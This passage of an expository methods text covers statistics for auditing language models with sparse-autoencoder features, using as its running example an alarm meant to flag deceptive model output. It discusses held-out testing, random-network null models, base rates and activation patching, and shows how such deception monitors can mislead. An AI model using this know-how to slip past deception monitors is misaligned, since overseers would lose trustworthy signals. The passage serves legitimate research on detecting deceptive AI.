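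When the left-out run is one in which A came first, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the other three runs. The left-out A is 10, closer to B's average, and the left-out B is 20, closer to A's. The classifier gets both wrong. The same happens in every round, so its accuracy is 0%.

An auditor could run into this by making the deceptive passage longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, then leaving out one pair at a time. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the possible confound alone (here, passage length) and on simulated data with no effect. Either check can reveal a fault before anyone interprets the main result.

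### Correcting for selection

A researcher who can't set aside data for a separate test can try to calculate how much the selection has inflated the result. In 2009 Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that methods for this did not yet exist for fMRI. Statisticians have since developed a family of such methods, called selective inference. They calculate how likely each possible score is for a feature that has passed the selection rule, rather than for any feature.

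With the threshold of 4.42, a feature that scores 4.75 has a corrected estimate of about 2, because features with a true effect of 2 average 4.75 when they pass. A feature that scores 5.5 has a corrected estimate of about 5.1. A score just above the threshold therefore gives very little information about the size of an effect, but scores well above it need only a small correction.

The calculation requires an exact selection rule. An auditor who looked through a list of features and chose one that seemed promising can't write that rule down, so the only good option is to test the feature on fresh passages.

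Lindquist and Gelman suggest fitting one model to all the effects together, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average. The noisier an estimate is, the further it moves. If true effects vary around zero with variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance 1, the best estimate for a feature with score $z$ is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1}\, z$$

With $\tau^2 = 0.25$, a score of 4.4 shrinks to about 0.9. Shrinkage uses all the data and works for every feature at once, but it depends on describing well how the true effects vary. If most features have no effect and a few have large ones, the simple formula shrinks the large effects too much. Lindquist and Gelman therefore propose modeling the effects as a mixture of small and large ones.

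Both methods are more useful to the auditor for ranking candidates than for approving an alarm. A test on new passages needs fewer assumptions and also checks the rest of the procedure.

### Prompts from the same template

Fresh prompts add little information if they are near copies of the old ones. A researcher who writes ten templates and fills each with 50 names has 500 prompts, but a feature that responds to the wording of one template will respond to all 50 of its prompts.

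In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) describes the general mistake of treating related observations as independent. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

If each template has $m$ prompts, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in results comes from differences between templates, then $n$ prompts carry as much information as

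$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The share $\rho$ is an intraclass correlation, with templates in place of people. For 500 prompts from ten templates and $\rho = 0.3$, the effective number is about 32. Adding more names to the same ten templates could never raise it above 33, whereas ten new templates would double it.

The paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues makes a similar distinction for brain scans. New runs from the same people are enough to support a claim about those people, but a claim about people in general requires scans of new people. Likewise, testing a circuit on new names in the same ten templates is enough to support a claim about how it handles those templates, but a claim about the task in general requires new templates.

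### How the auditor should split the passages

Suppose an auditor has 60 scenarios, each with five honest and five deceptive passages. The auditor should divide the data by scenario, so that all ten passages from a scenario stay together. If the auditor uses an honest invoice to choose the feature and the forged version of that invoice to test it, the test isn't independent.

| Scenarios | Passages | Use |
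|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | Choose the layer, dictionary and feature |
| 10 | 100 | Set the threshold |
| 20 | 200 | Test the finished alarm once |

The same split works for the full set of 90 alarms. The auditor chooses every feature and threshold on the first 40 scenarios, decides how to combine the alarms, and then runs the combination on the last 20.

The final test contains 100 deceptive passages. With $\rho = 0.3$, they provide about as much information as 45 independent passages. If the alarm catches 80% of the 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 92%. With 100 scenarios and one deceptive passage from each, the range would narrow to 72–88%.

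One hundred honest passages are too few to measure the rate of false alarms. An alarm that fires on 1% of honest text has about a 37% chance of not firing on any of the 100, even if the passages are independent. Ordinary text is easy to collect, so the auditor should run the finished alarm on many thousands of passages from varied sources and read those that set it off.

The auditor also needs a test on kinds of deception that the 60 scenarios leave out. Fiedler (2011) points out that researchers select stimuli and task settings, as well as voxels, that favour an effect. Someone who expects the feature to detect lies may unintentionally write unusually obvious ones. A colleague who hasn't seen the feature's top examples could write the scenarios for this test, and the auditor should report its result separately from that on familiar scenarios.

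The auditor has to report the final test whether or not the alarm passes. Otherwise readers will hear only about the alarms that passed, including those that passed by chance. Yarkoni objects to publishing only significant correlations for the same reason. If the alarm fails and the auditor changes its threshold in response, the 20 test scenarios become part of the selection data, and the revised alarm has to be tested on new scenarios.

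## False positives and the choice of a null model

Testing a finished deception detector on new passages shows how well it separates honest from deceptive text, but not whether its score depends on anything the model learned about deception. To find out, an auditor needs a null model, a comparison system that lacks the structure in question. If the same analysis does equally well on the null model, its success on the real one isn't evidence for that structure.

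### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon to show what happens when researchers run thousands of tests without correcting for how many they run. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, in 10-second blocks separated by 12 seconds of rest, and asked it to work out what the people were feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, as they would for a living volunteer.

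A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

If there is no real effect anywhere and a researcher runs $m$ independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^m$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $m = 8{,}064$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.97%, and the expected number is $\alpha m$, or about eight. But neighbouring voxels aren't independent, partly because the researchers blurred the images, as is usual. False alarms therefore tend to come in clumps, so their number varies a lot from scan to scan, and a minimum group size of three removes few of them.

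Researchers can correct for this in two main ways. One is to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of any false alarm at all. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the salmon's voxels would need a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. The auditor's threshold of 4.42 for 10,000 features comes from the same rule. The other way is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the detections. This is more lenient, but the salmon's voxels still fail, because eight false alarms are expected among the 16 detections, or about half. When Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds of correction, no voxels remained, even with the limits relaxed from 5% to 25%.

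These corrections were already available in all the main fMRI software. In a fuller article on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues found that 347 of 490 fMRI studies (71%) in five journals in 2008 had used a correction, compared with 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Many of the other researchers relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, but they used the same cutoffs whether testing 15,000 voxels or 45,000.

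### A correction with the wrong noise model

How well a correction works depends on its assumptions about noise. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the standard corrections on scans of 499 healthy people lying at rest. They analysed the scans as if the volunteers had been doing a task at times the researchers had made up, so any group "activation" was a false positive. A correct method would have produced a false positive in 5% of their three million group analyses. With some settings, the three most common software packages produced one in up to 70%, according to the abstract, quoted in Andrew Gelman's blog post *fMRI clusterf* (2016).

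The failure occurred in cluster inference, in which the software keeps the voxels that pass an initial threshold, joins neighbouring ones into clusters, and tests whether any cluster is larger than noise would produce. This test requires a model of how noise spreads through the brain. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) identifies two wrong assumptions in the standard model. The model assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, but distant voxels in real scans are more alike than that curve predicts. It also assumed that the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain. As a result, noise produced large clusters more often than the model predicted.

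The problem was worst with a lenient initial threshold of 0.01. At 0.001 the methods generally did much better, and testing voxels one at a time worked well. Flandin and Friston (2017) replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster inference fails only with a lenient initial threshold, and that this was already well known. Many researchers had used such a threshold anyway.

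The researchers had written in the abstract that their results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question. They soon asked the journal to replace such statements. The NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) gives the new wording, which refers only to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. The journal refused at first, as Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) reported, but later published a correction. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting.

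That count includes every study at risk, whether or not its findings are wrong. The 70% chance of a false positive applies only when there is no real effect to find. Suppose 1,000 studies use the worst setting, 800 of them look for a real effect and detect it, and the other 200 look for an effect that doesn't exist. Of those 200, 140 would report a false positive, so 140 of the 940 positive studies, or about 15%, would be wrong.

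A permutation test avoids both wrong assumptions. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles which volunteers belong to which group, repeats the analysis, and records the size of the largest cluster. After many shuffles, the researcher sets the significance threshold at the size that the largest cluster exceeds in only 5% of them. In Eklund and colleagues' data, the test gave the correct error rate for comparisons between groups.

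A related test for a single group sometimes gave the wrong error rate, especially on scans from Oulu in Finland. Eklund and colleagues found that the made-up task had coincided with signal changes near large veins, in the same place in many volunteers. They got the correct error rate only after removing such artefacts. The volunteers' scans shared structure even though they had been chosen because no effect was expected.

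Features often fire together, so a threshold for 10,000 independent tests is stricter than necessary. The auditor can instead use a permutation test, which means swapping the "honest" and "deceptive" labels in randomly chosen scenarios, rerunning the whole search, and recording the best score, many times over. If the best score with the real labels beats 95% of those scores, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

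### Plausible features in random networks

Interpretability researchers have usually taken their null models from the networks themselves. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. A person judging the maps by eye could have mistaken the outline of the object for the features the network relied on.

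In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for probes. They gave every word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising which one goes with each word. If a probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 92%, most of its success could come from memorising.

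SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some versions were entirely random, while another kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) and their counterparts at the output. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they showed a model passages with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks showed where the described feature fires.

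In the larger models, features from trained and random networks had similar scores. Several other common measures, such as explained variance, also differed less between the two than one would hope. An auditor who relied on the average description score could therefore conclude that an SAE had found learned concepts in an untrained network.

The reason may be that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

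$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. If one entry stood for the word "invoice", an SAE trained on the output could still find a feature for it. This equation leaves out the nonlinear steps in networks. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that those steps can even make activations easier to describe with a few features, but the experiments don't show which explanation matters more in language models.

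The features did differ in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spread its activity over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "invoice" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract concepts. In random networks it stayed low, so most features seemed to detect one token or a few. A description such as "the word 'invoice'" is easy to write and easy to confirm, which helps explain the good scores.

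Other work has found clearer differences. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in their smallest models. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because a word is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. They argue that the average score is poor evidence that SAEs find more in trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

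### Random parts in the autoencoder

A null model can also keep the network unchanged and randomise parts of the tool used to interpret it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained partly randomised SAEs on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and another fixed the encoder directions instead. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

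The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. In one comparison, their descriptions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and they were as good for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, the soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a useful direction can end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The dictionary for Gemma has 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, so the random start closest to a given direction will typically have a cosine of 0.09 to it, and can turn until the cosine is about 0.67. That is just short of the 0.7 at which most researchers count two features as the same. The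 result shows that imprecise features can score well, but it doesn't establish this for random features.

The fully frozen versions are better null models, and they did worse on most tests. At one setting, an ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for an SAE with a random decoder and 60% for one with a random encoder. On fact editing, SAEs with a random decoder scored 0.57–0.62, while ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72–0.74. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. SAE training therefore contributes something these tests can detect.

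The exception is the test most like the auditor's, in which Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single feature that best detected a concept, such as a reviewer's sentiment or a person's profession. At one setting, an SAE with a random decoder matched the ordinary SAE's score of 0.70, and one with a random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept.

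Testing on fresh passages doesn't solve this problem, because a random direction in a trained model's activations can truly separate deceptive text from honest text to some extent, and will still do so on new text. The auditor should therefore draw as many random directions as the SAE has features, choose the best one on the selection passages, and test it alongside the deception feature. If the feature catches 80% of the deceptive passages and the random direction catches 77%, the SAE has added little.

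A null model shows how easily a method produces false positives. Testing whether the method also finds real features requires data whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When every feature was equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost no features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so these SAEs would be more likely to miss a deception feature if it were rare.

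### Methods that can solve the task themselves

Researchers use causal abstraction to test the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. For indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, a proposed algorithm first determines whether the giver is the name mentioned first or second, then answers with the other name. The researcher looks for a part of the activation that encodes the giver's position. Copying that part from a sentence with the opposite order should switch the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted result.

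Information may be spread across many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which rearranges the activation so that the note occupies a separate part. They make the swap there and then reverse the map. The map is usually a rotation that they train to make the swaps work.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function, then, under certain conditions, every network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with every algorithm for that task. One condition is that each layer keeps all the information about the input. A perfect score with such a flexible map therefore doesn't favour one algorithm over another.

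Sutter and colleagues also tested random networks, which the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes that the network solves the task. Using small neural networks as alignment maps, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't complete the sentences correctly. This is probably because random activations still contain both names and their order, so a flexible map can learn to work out the answer and feed it back in a form that produces the right output. The researcher then attributes the map's algorithm to the network.

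These maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. Testing on new names would have exposed the problem even without a random network. Rotations were less misleading. In the 410-million-parameter model, a rotation came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also perform part of the task themselves. A random network is a more important control when the method can learn more by itself.

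### A test against 20 random networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues turn this kind of control into a significance test. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and records how well the explanation fits, for example a probe's accuracy, as $T_{\text{obs}}$. The researcher then makes $B$ random versions of the network, repeats the whole analysis on each, and records the results $T_1, \ldots, T_B$. The p-value is

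$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If it were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B + 1$, so it would come first only once in $B + 1$ times.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on BERT with $B = 20$. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. No layer did significantly better than the random networks, although BERT's advantage grew in the later layers. Every layer did far better than guessing, which by the usual standard would have been enough to report that BERT represents sentiment throughout.

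They also trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, on 500 sentences. Probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks, but probes on the other layers did not. Even in the middle layers, the advantage over the random networks was much smaller than the advantage over a simple baseline. The test thus removed many findings but kept those in the layers where earlier research had located this kind of information.

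Twenty random networks are too few for a sensitive test. If none of them matches the trained network, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and if one does, it is 0.095. At the 5% level, a layer is significant only if it beats all twenty. The sentiment result is therefore only weak evidence that training made no difference, particularly in the later layers. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers also creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests requires a p-value below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

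### Where the salmon comparison breaks down

The salmon's brain had no response to the photographs, so another scan would probably have picked out different voxels. A random BERT does respond to film reviews. Each word has its own vector, and even if that vector is random, it is the same every time the word appears. Averaging the vectors in a review gives

$$h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_w c_w v_w$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the review, $c_w$ counts how often word $w$ appears, and $v_w$ is its vector. If the vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other, a probe with the direction $v_{\text{great}} - v_{\text{awful}}$ gives approximately

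$$(v_{\text{great}} - v_{\text{awful}}) \cdot h \approx \frac{c_{\text{great}} - c_{\text{awful}}}{n}$$

The probe counts words, which is a reasonable way to guess whether a review is positive. A random network's later layers scramble the vectors further but don't erase the information.

A stricter threshold removed the salmon's voxels, but it wouldn't remove this result. More reviews would only make the random network's advantage over guessing more certain. Sentiment can be read from the random network's activations, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

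The closest counterpart to the salmon is another control that Heap and colleagues ran. They kept the trained Pythia model but replaced the input vectors with fresh random noise at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. Feature descriptions then scored close to chance. The scoring method therefore finds almost nothing when there is almost nothing to find, but it can't distinguish structure that the network learned from structure that was already in the text.

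Random weights can also be too weak a control. A random layer may blur information that almost any sensible layer would keep, so a trained layer could outperform it just by passing its input along. The kind of random network also matters. Heap and colleagues found that networks given random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained weights resembled the trained network more closely than networks with the real starting weights did. Researchers who compare a finding against "a random network" should therefore say which kind they used.

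### What each null model rules out

Each control destroys a different kind of structure. The table shows which explanations a researcher can reject when the trained model does clearly better than the control.

| Null model | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The method fitted noise in the labels | The words alone give the answer |
| Random weights and embeddings | Word identity and the network's architecture are enough | The trained embeddings supply the information |
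| Random weights, trained embeddings | Word meanings are enough | The network has the information but doesn't use it |
| Random directions in the trained model | Any large set of directions would do | The feature tracks topic or style |
| Random circuits of the same size | Any circuit of that size would do | Many other circuits work equally well |

A random BERT would pass the shuffled-label test, because its activations are truly related to sentiment. For claims about later layers, a stronger control keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the layers above them. Méloux and colleagues used this control to study whether a Pythia model represents where places are. They found that the embeddings alone held some of this information, and that the model's final layers did better than random layers on top of the same embeddings.

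Random circuits of the same size as a discovered circuit are often easy to beat. GPT-2 has 32,491 edges in Mahale's analysis. If 20 of them carry out a task, a random circuit of 20 edges has about a 1% chance of including any of them. Any search that finds a few useful edges will do better. Being more consistent than random circuits, as Mahale's discovered circuits were, is therefore a minimum requirement. The comparison is also uneven because the search fitted only the discovered circuit to the prompts. A fairer control runs the same search on a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues note that exhaustive searches of toy networks have found several incompatible explanations even when the weights were random.

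The right control depends on what the auditor wants to claim about the alarm. To claim that the model has learned a concept of deception, the auditor should compare the model with networks that have random layers on top of its trained embeddings, repeating the search for a feature in each one. If those networks do equally well, the alarm probably responds to words such as "secretly" or "forged". It could still help screen text, but it would miss a model that lies in ordinary language. To justify using an SAE, the auditor should compare its feature with the best random direction, which takes far less computing to find.

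### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". They propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with an error and a range of uncertainty. A researcher first has to specify three things: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. For an explanation $e$, the expected error is

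$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The best explanation is the one with the lowest expected error.

Suppose the auditor's explanation is that deleting the deception feature lowers the rate of false answers by 30 percentage points on any topic. The auditor deletes the feature and finds drops of 40 points for finance, 30 for medicine and 5 for law. The errors are 10, 0 and 25 points, or about 12 on average. Another explanation, that the feature matters only for finance and medicine, might have a lower error. The auditor can compare the two explanations by their average error, and repeat the comparison with new prompts to see how often the same explanation has the lower one.

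Researchers would then report all the explanations that fit about equally well, much as they report a confidence interval for a medical trial. If the question isn't identifiable, as with dictionaries A and B, several explanations will remain, and readers can see that the choice between them is arbitrary.

The proposal doesn't specify which questions researchers should ask. An auditor who asks mostly about finance and one who asks mostly about law may correctly estimate different best explanations of the same feature. Méloux and colleagues accept this and describe the framework as tentative. Their experiments apply only the test against random networks, so they don't establish how large the set of equally good explanations would be for a circuit or an SAE in a large model.

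## Why a repeatable result can still be wrong

A feature labelled "deception" could reappear in every training run, work on new passages, beat the best random direction and still not detect deception. Suppose it fires on any text about lying. It would fire when the model honestly summarises a crime novel, but not when the model puts a false figure in a sales report. The feature would be reliable, because it gives the same result every time, but it would not be what psychologists call valid, because it doesn't measure deception.

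*A precision neuroscience approach to estimating reliability of neural responses* notes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Low reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else, but high reliability doesn't show what the repeatable part of the score consists of.

### Head movement as a stable trait

Some errors in fMRI repeat from scan to scan, and head movement is the best-studied example. In *Longitudinal test-retest neuroimaging data from healthy young adults in southwest China*, people's movement in one scan correlated at 0.49 to 0.67 with their movement in another, even when the scans were more than 800 days apart. *Genetic and environmental influences on MRI scan quantity and quality* compared twins and estimated that genes explain 29–65% of the differences in movement between people.

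Movement also distorts functional connectivity, making distant regions look less connected than they are and nearby regions more connected. Someone who fidgets on both visits has similar distortion in both scans, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) counts it as a lasting difference between people.

Suppose lasting differences in brain activity account for 30% of the variance in a connectivity score, lasting differences in movement for another 30%, and random error for 40%. The ICC is 0.6. Completely removing the effect of movement would lower the ICC to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, but it would raise the score's correlation with the brain activity it is meant to measure from √0.3 to √0.43, or from 0.55 to 0.65.

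Something similar seems to happen with global signal regression, which removes the signal shared across the whole brain, including much of the effect of movement and breathing. *Test-retest reliability of the human functional connectome over consecutive days* found that it lowered the reliability of networks and most individual edges. Yet *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (2016) found that methods that included it left the weakest link between connectivity and movement.

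The gain in validity is less certain than the loss of reliability. The same benchmark found that global signal regression exposes another artefact, which depends on the distance between regions. In *Resting-state test–retest reliability of a priori defined canonical networks* (2017), Varikuti, Hoffstaedter and colleagues got the most reliable results without any such correction, but did not find the negative correlations that earlier work had reported between certain networks, and took this as a sign of poorer validity. However, removing the shared signal is enough to push some correlations below zero, so those negative correlations are a questionable test of validity.

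### False links between brain and behaviour

A repeatable error does the most harm when it is related to the trait being studied. According to Kay, Montez and colleagues, some researchers concluded that autism weakens long-distance connections in the brain, when the autistic volunteers had simply moved more in the scanner. *Data quality influences observed links between functional connectivity and behavior* (2017) reports that 23 of 122 volunteer measures in the Human Connectome Project, including fluid intelligence and reading ability, correlated with head movement.

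Kay, Montez and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this problem in *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*. A trait such as weight stays the same during a scan, but movement varies from second to second. The researchers therefore split each child's scan into the half with more movement and the half with less, and checked whether the trait's link to connectivity differed between the halves.

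Among 7,270 American children, head movement had significantly inflated the links between fMRI scans and 19 of 45 traits, even after standard cleaning. When the researchers also dropped readings with 0.2 millimetres or more of movement, the number fell to one, no more than chance would produce in 45 tests at the 5% level. But movement had also hidden part of the link for 17 traits, and dropping those readings didn't lower that number.

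Removing still more data can make results worse. *Excessive data censoring in fMRI undermines individual precision and weakens brain-behavior associations* (Mejia, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared scans of 5 to 30 minutes with about 90 minutes of other data from the same 38 people. The strictest procedure also dropped readings next to each movement. Among people who moved more than average, it discarded 34% of the data but reduced the noise by at most 18%, so the estimates became less accurate.

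The 90 minutes of comparison data also came from fMRI, so an artefact that survived cleaning in both recordings would count as accuracy. Mejia and colleagues partly address this with repeated scans of 1,087 people. If movement itself distorts connectivity, the same person's connectivity should change between sessions with more and less movement. After the researchers dropped high-movement readings, this within-person link was much weaker, but people who tended to move more still had different connectivity from people who moved less. That suggests a real difference between the people, and removing every trace of movement from the data would remove that difference too.

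Artefacts can be repeatable enough to identify people. In *Physiological and motion signatures in static and time-varying functional connectivity*, Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and Mitsis (2021) built artificial scans in which only the effects of movement, breathing and heartbeat were real and the rest was random. They could match these scans to the right person up to 40% of the time. But cleaning these effects from the real scans made people easier to identify, so much of what repeats in connectivity is probably neural. A repeatable neural signal may still be irrelevant to a given question. In *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems*, Mantwill, Gell and colleagues (2022) found that the connections that identify people differ from those that predict their behaviour.

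An SAE feature can also recur across training runs without representing what the auditor thinks it does. If the deceptive passages in the auditor's collection are longer or more formal than the honest ones, every SAE may contain a feature for length or formality that separates the two groups. Finding that feature with ten different training seeds would show that it recurs, but not that it has anything to do with deception.

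### Reverse inference

Neuroimagers often reason from an active region to a mental process. For example, they see activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that is important for speech, and conclude that the volunteer was using language. This is reverse inference, because the experiment provides evidence in the other direction, about which regions become active when people use language. Bayes' rule connects the two:

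$$P(\text{process} \mid \text{activity}) = \frac{P(\text{activity} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process})}{P(\text{activity})}$$

In 2006 Russell Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area using a database of published imaging experiments. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%). If the probability of language use is 50% before the scan, activity in Broca's area raises it to 69%. That is evidence of language use, but much weaker evidence than a phrase like "the language area" suggests.

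The result depends on the starting probability. If we start from the share of language comparisons in the database, which was only 27%, the probability after seeing activity is 166/365, or 45%. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out that the starting probability depends on the task. It should be high for a volunteer reading sentences and lower for one watching coloured dots.

Many brain regions are active in many tasks, so reverse inference (inferring a mental process from activity in a region) is weak. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* makes this point, and *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* makes the same criticism of research on moral judgement. Joshua Greene and colleagues had proposed that some moral judgements rely on emotion and others on deliberate reasoning, and cited activity in different brain regions as support. If those regions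 take part in many other processes, their activity hardly tests the theory.

An auditor who infers deception from an active feature makes the same kind of inference. Suppose the feature fires on 80% of deceptive passages and 2% of honest ones. It is 40 times as likely to fire on a deceptive passage as on an honest one, whereas Broca's area was only 2.3 times as likely to be active in a language comparison as in other comparisons. Even so, the probability that a passage is deceptive when the feature fires also depends on how common deception is.

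| Share of passages that are deceptive | Probability that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

If 100 of 100,000 passages are deceptive, the alarm catches 80 of them but also goes off for 1,998 honest ones. The auditor's test set doesn't show this because it has equal numbers of each kind. To make half of the alarms correct, the auditor would have to cut the rate of false alarms from 2% to 0.08%.

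The alarm could still be useful for deciding what to read, since it would leave 2,078 passages to check instead of 100,000. A second check would also help if its errors were independent of the first's. If it had the same two rates, a passage that set off both would have about a 62% chance of being deceptive, even at a base rate of 0.1%. But a matching feature from another SAE would probably fire on the same crime novels, so agreement would add little evidence. The auditor needs a check that fails for different reasons, such as comparing the model's answer with its answer to the same question in a setting that gives no incentive to lie.

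### Testing what a network uses

An fMRI scan only records brain activity. Neuroscientists can study people with brain injuries or stimulate parts of the brain with magnetic pulses, but they can't replace a chosen pattern of activity with a different one without changing anything else. Researchers can do this in a neural network. If a feature is a by-product that the model doesn't use, changing it shouldn't affect the output.

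In the version of activation patching that Lan and colleagues describe, the researcher starts from an altered prompt that gives the wrong answer and restores component $k$'s activation from the original prompt:

$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{altered run with } k \text{ restored}) - F(\text{altered run})$$

Here $F$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. For a circuit, the researcher should also remove each component in turn and check that the circuit then reproduces the model less well. Without this check, the circuit may contain parts that do nothing.

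Lan and colleagues warn that the score can be misleading because altered prompts can produce activations unlike any in normal use, and because the choice of $F$ can change which component looks most important. For example, suppose that restoring component A raises the log-odds of the right answer from −6 to −2 on one prompt, restoring B raises them from −1 to 1 on another, and neither component affects the other prompt. Averaged over both prompts, A has twice the effect of B on the log-odds. But B has about four times the effect of A on the probability, since B raises it from 27% to 73% and A raises it from 0.2% to 12%.

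### Backup pathways

In language models, backup pathways can hide much of the effect of removing a component. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John. They found that three attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, wrote the right name into the output. When they switched off all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that a larger model compensated in a similar way for the loss of whole attention layers, and called this the hydra effect.

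If the auditor deletes the deception feature and the model lies as often as before, the model may still have been using the feature. Deleting it along with the features that become more active when it is gone would be a better test.

A large effect isn't conclusive either, because deleting the feature may have damaged the model more broadly. An auditor who sees fewer lies after the deletion should check that the model still writes fluently and answers other questions correctly. It would also help to compare the result with the effect of removing a random direction that accounts for an equally large share of the activation.

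### The subspace patching illusion

Patching a direction within an activation can cause the opposite error, where the patch has an effect only because it introduces information that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023.

Suppose an activation has two entries, $(u, w)$. The entry $u$ is 1 on deceptive passages and −1 on honest ones, but it has no effect on later layers. Changing $w$ would affect later layers, but $w$ is 0 on every passage, so neither entry explains how the model deceives.

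Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, moving an honest activation to the position that a deceptive one has along $v$:

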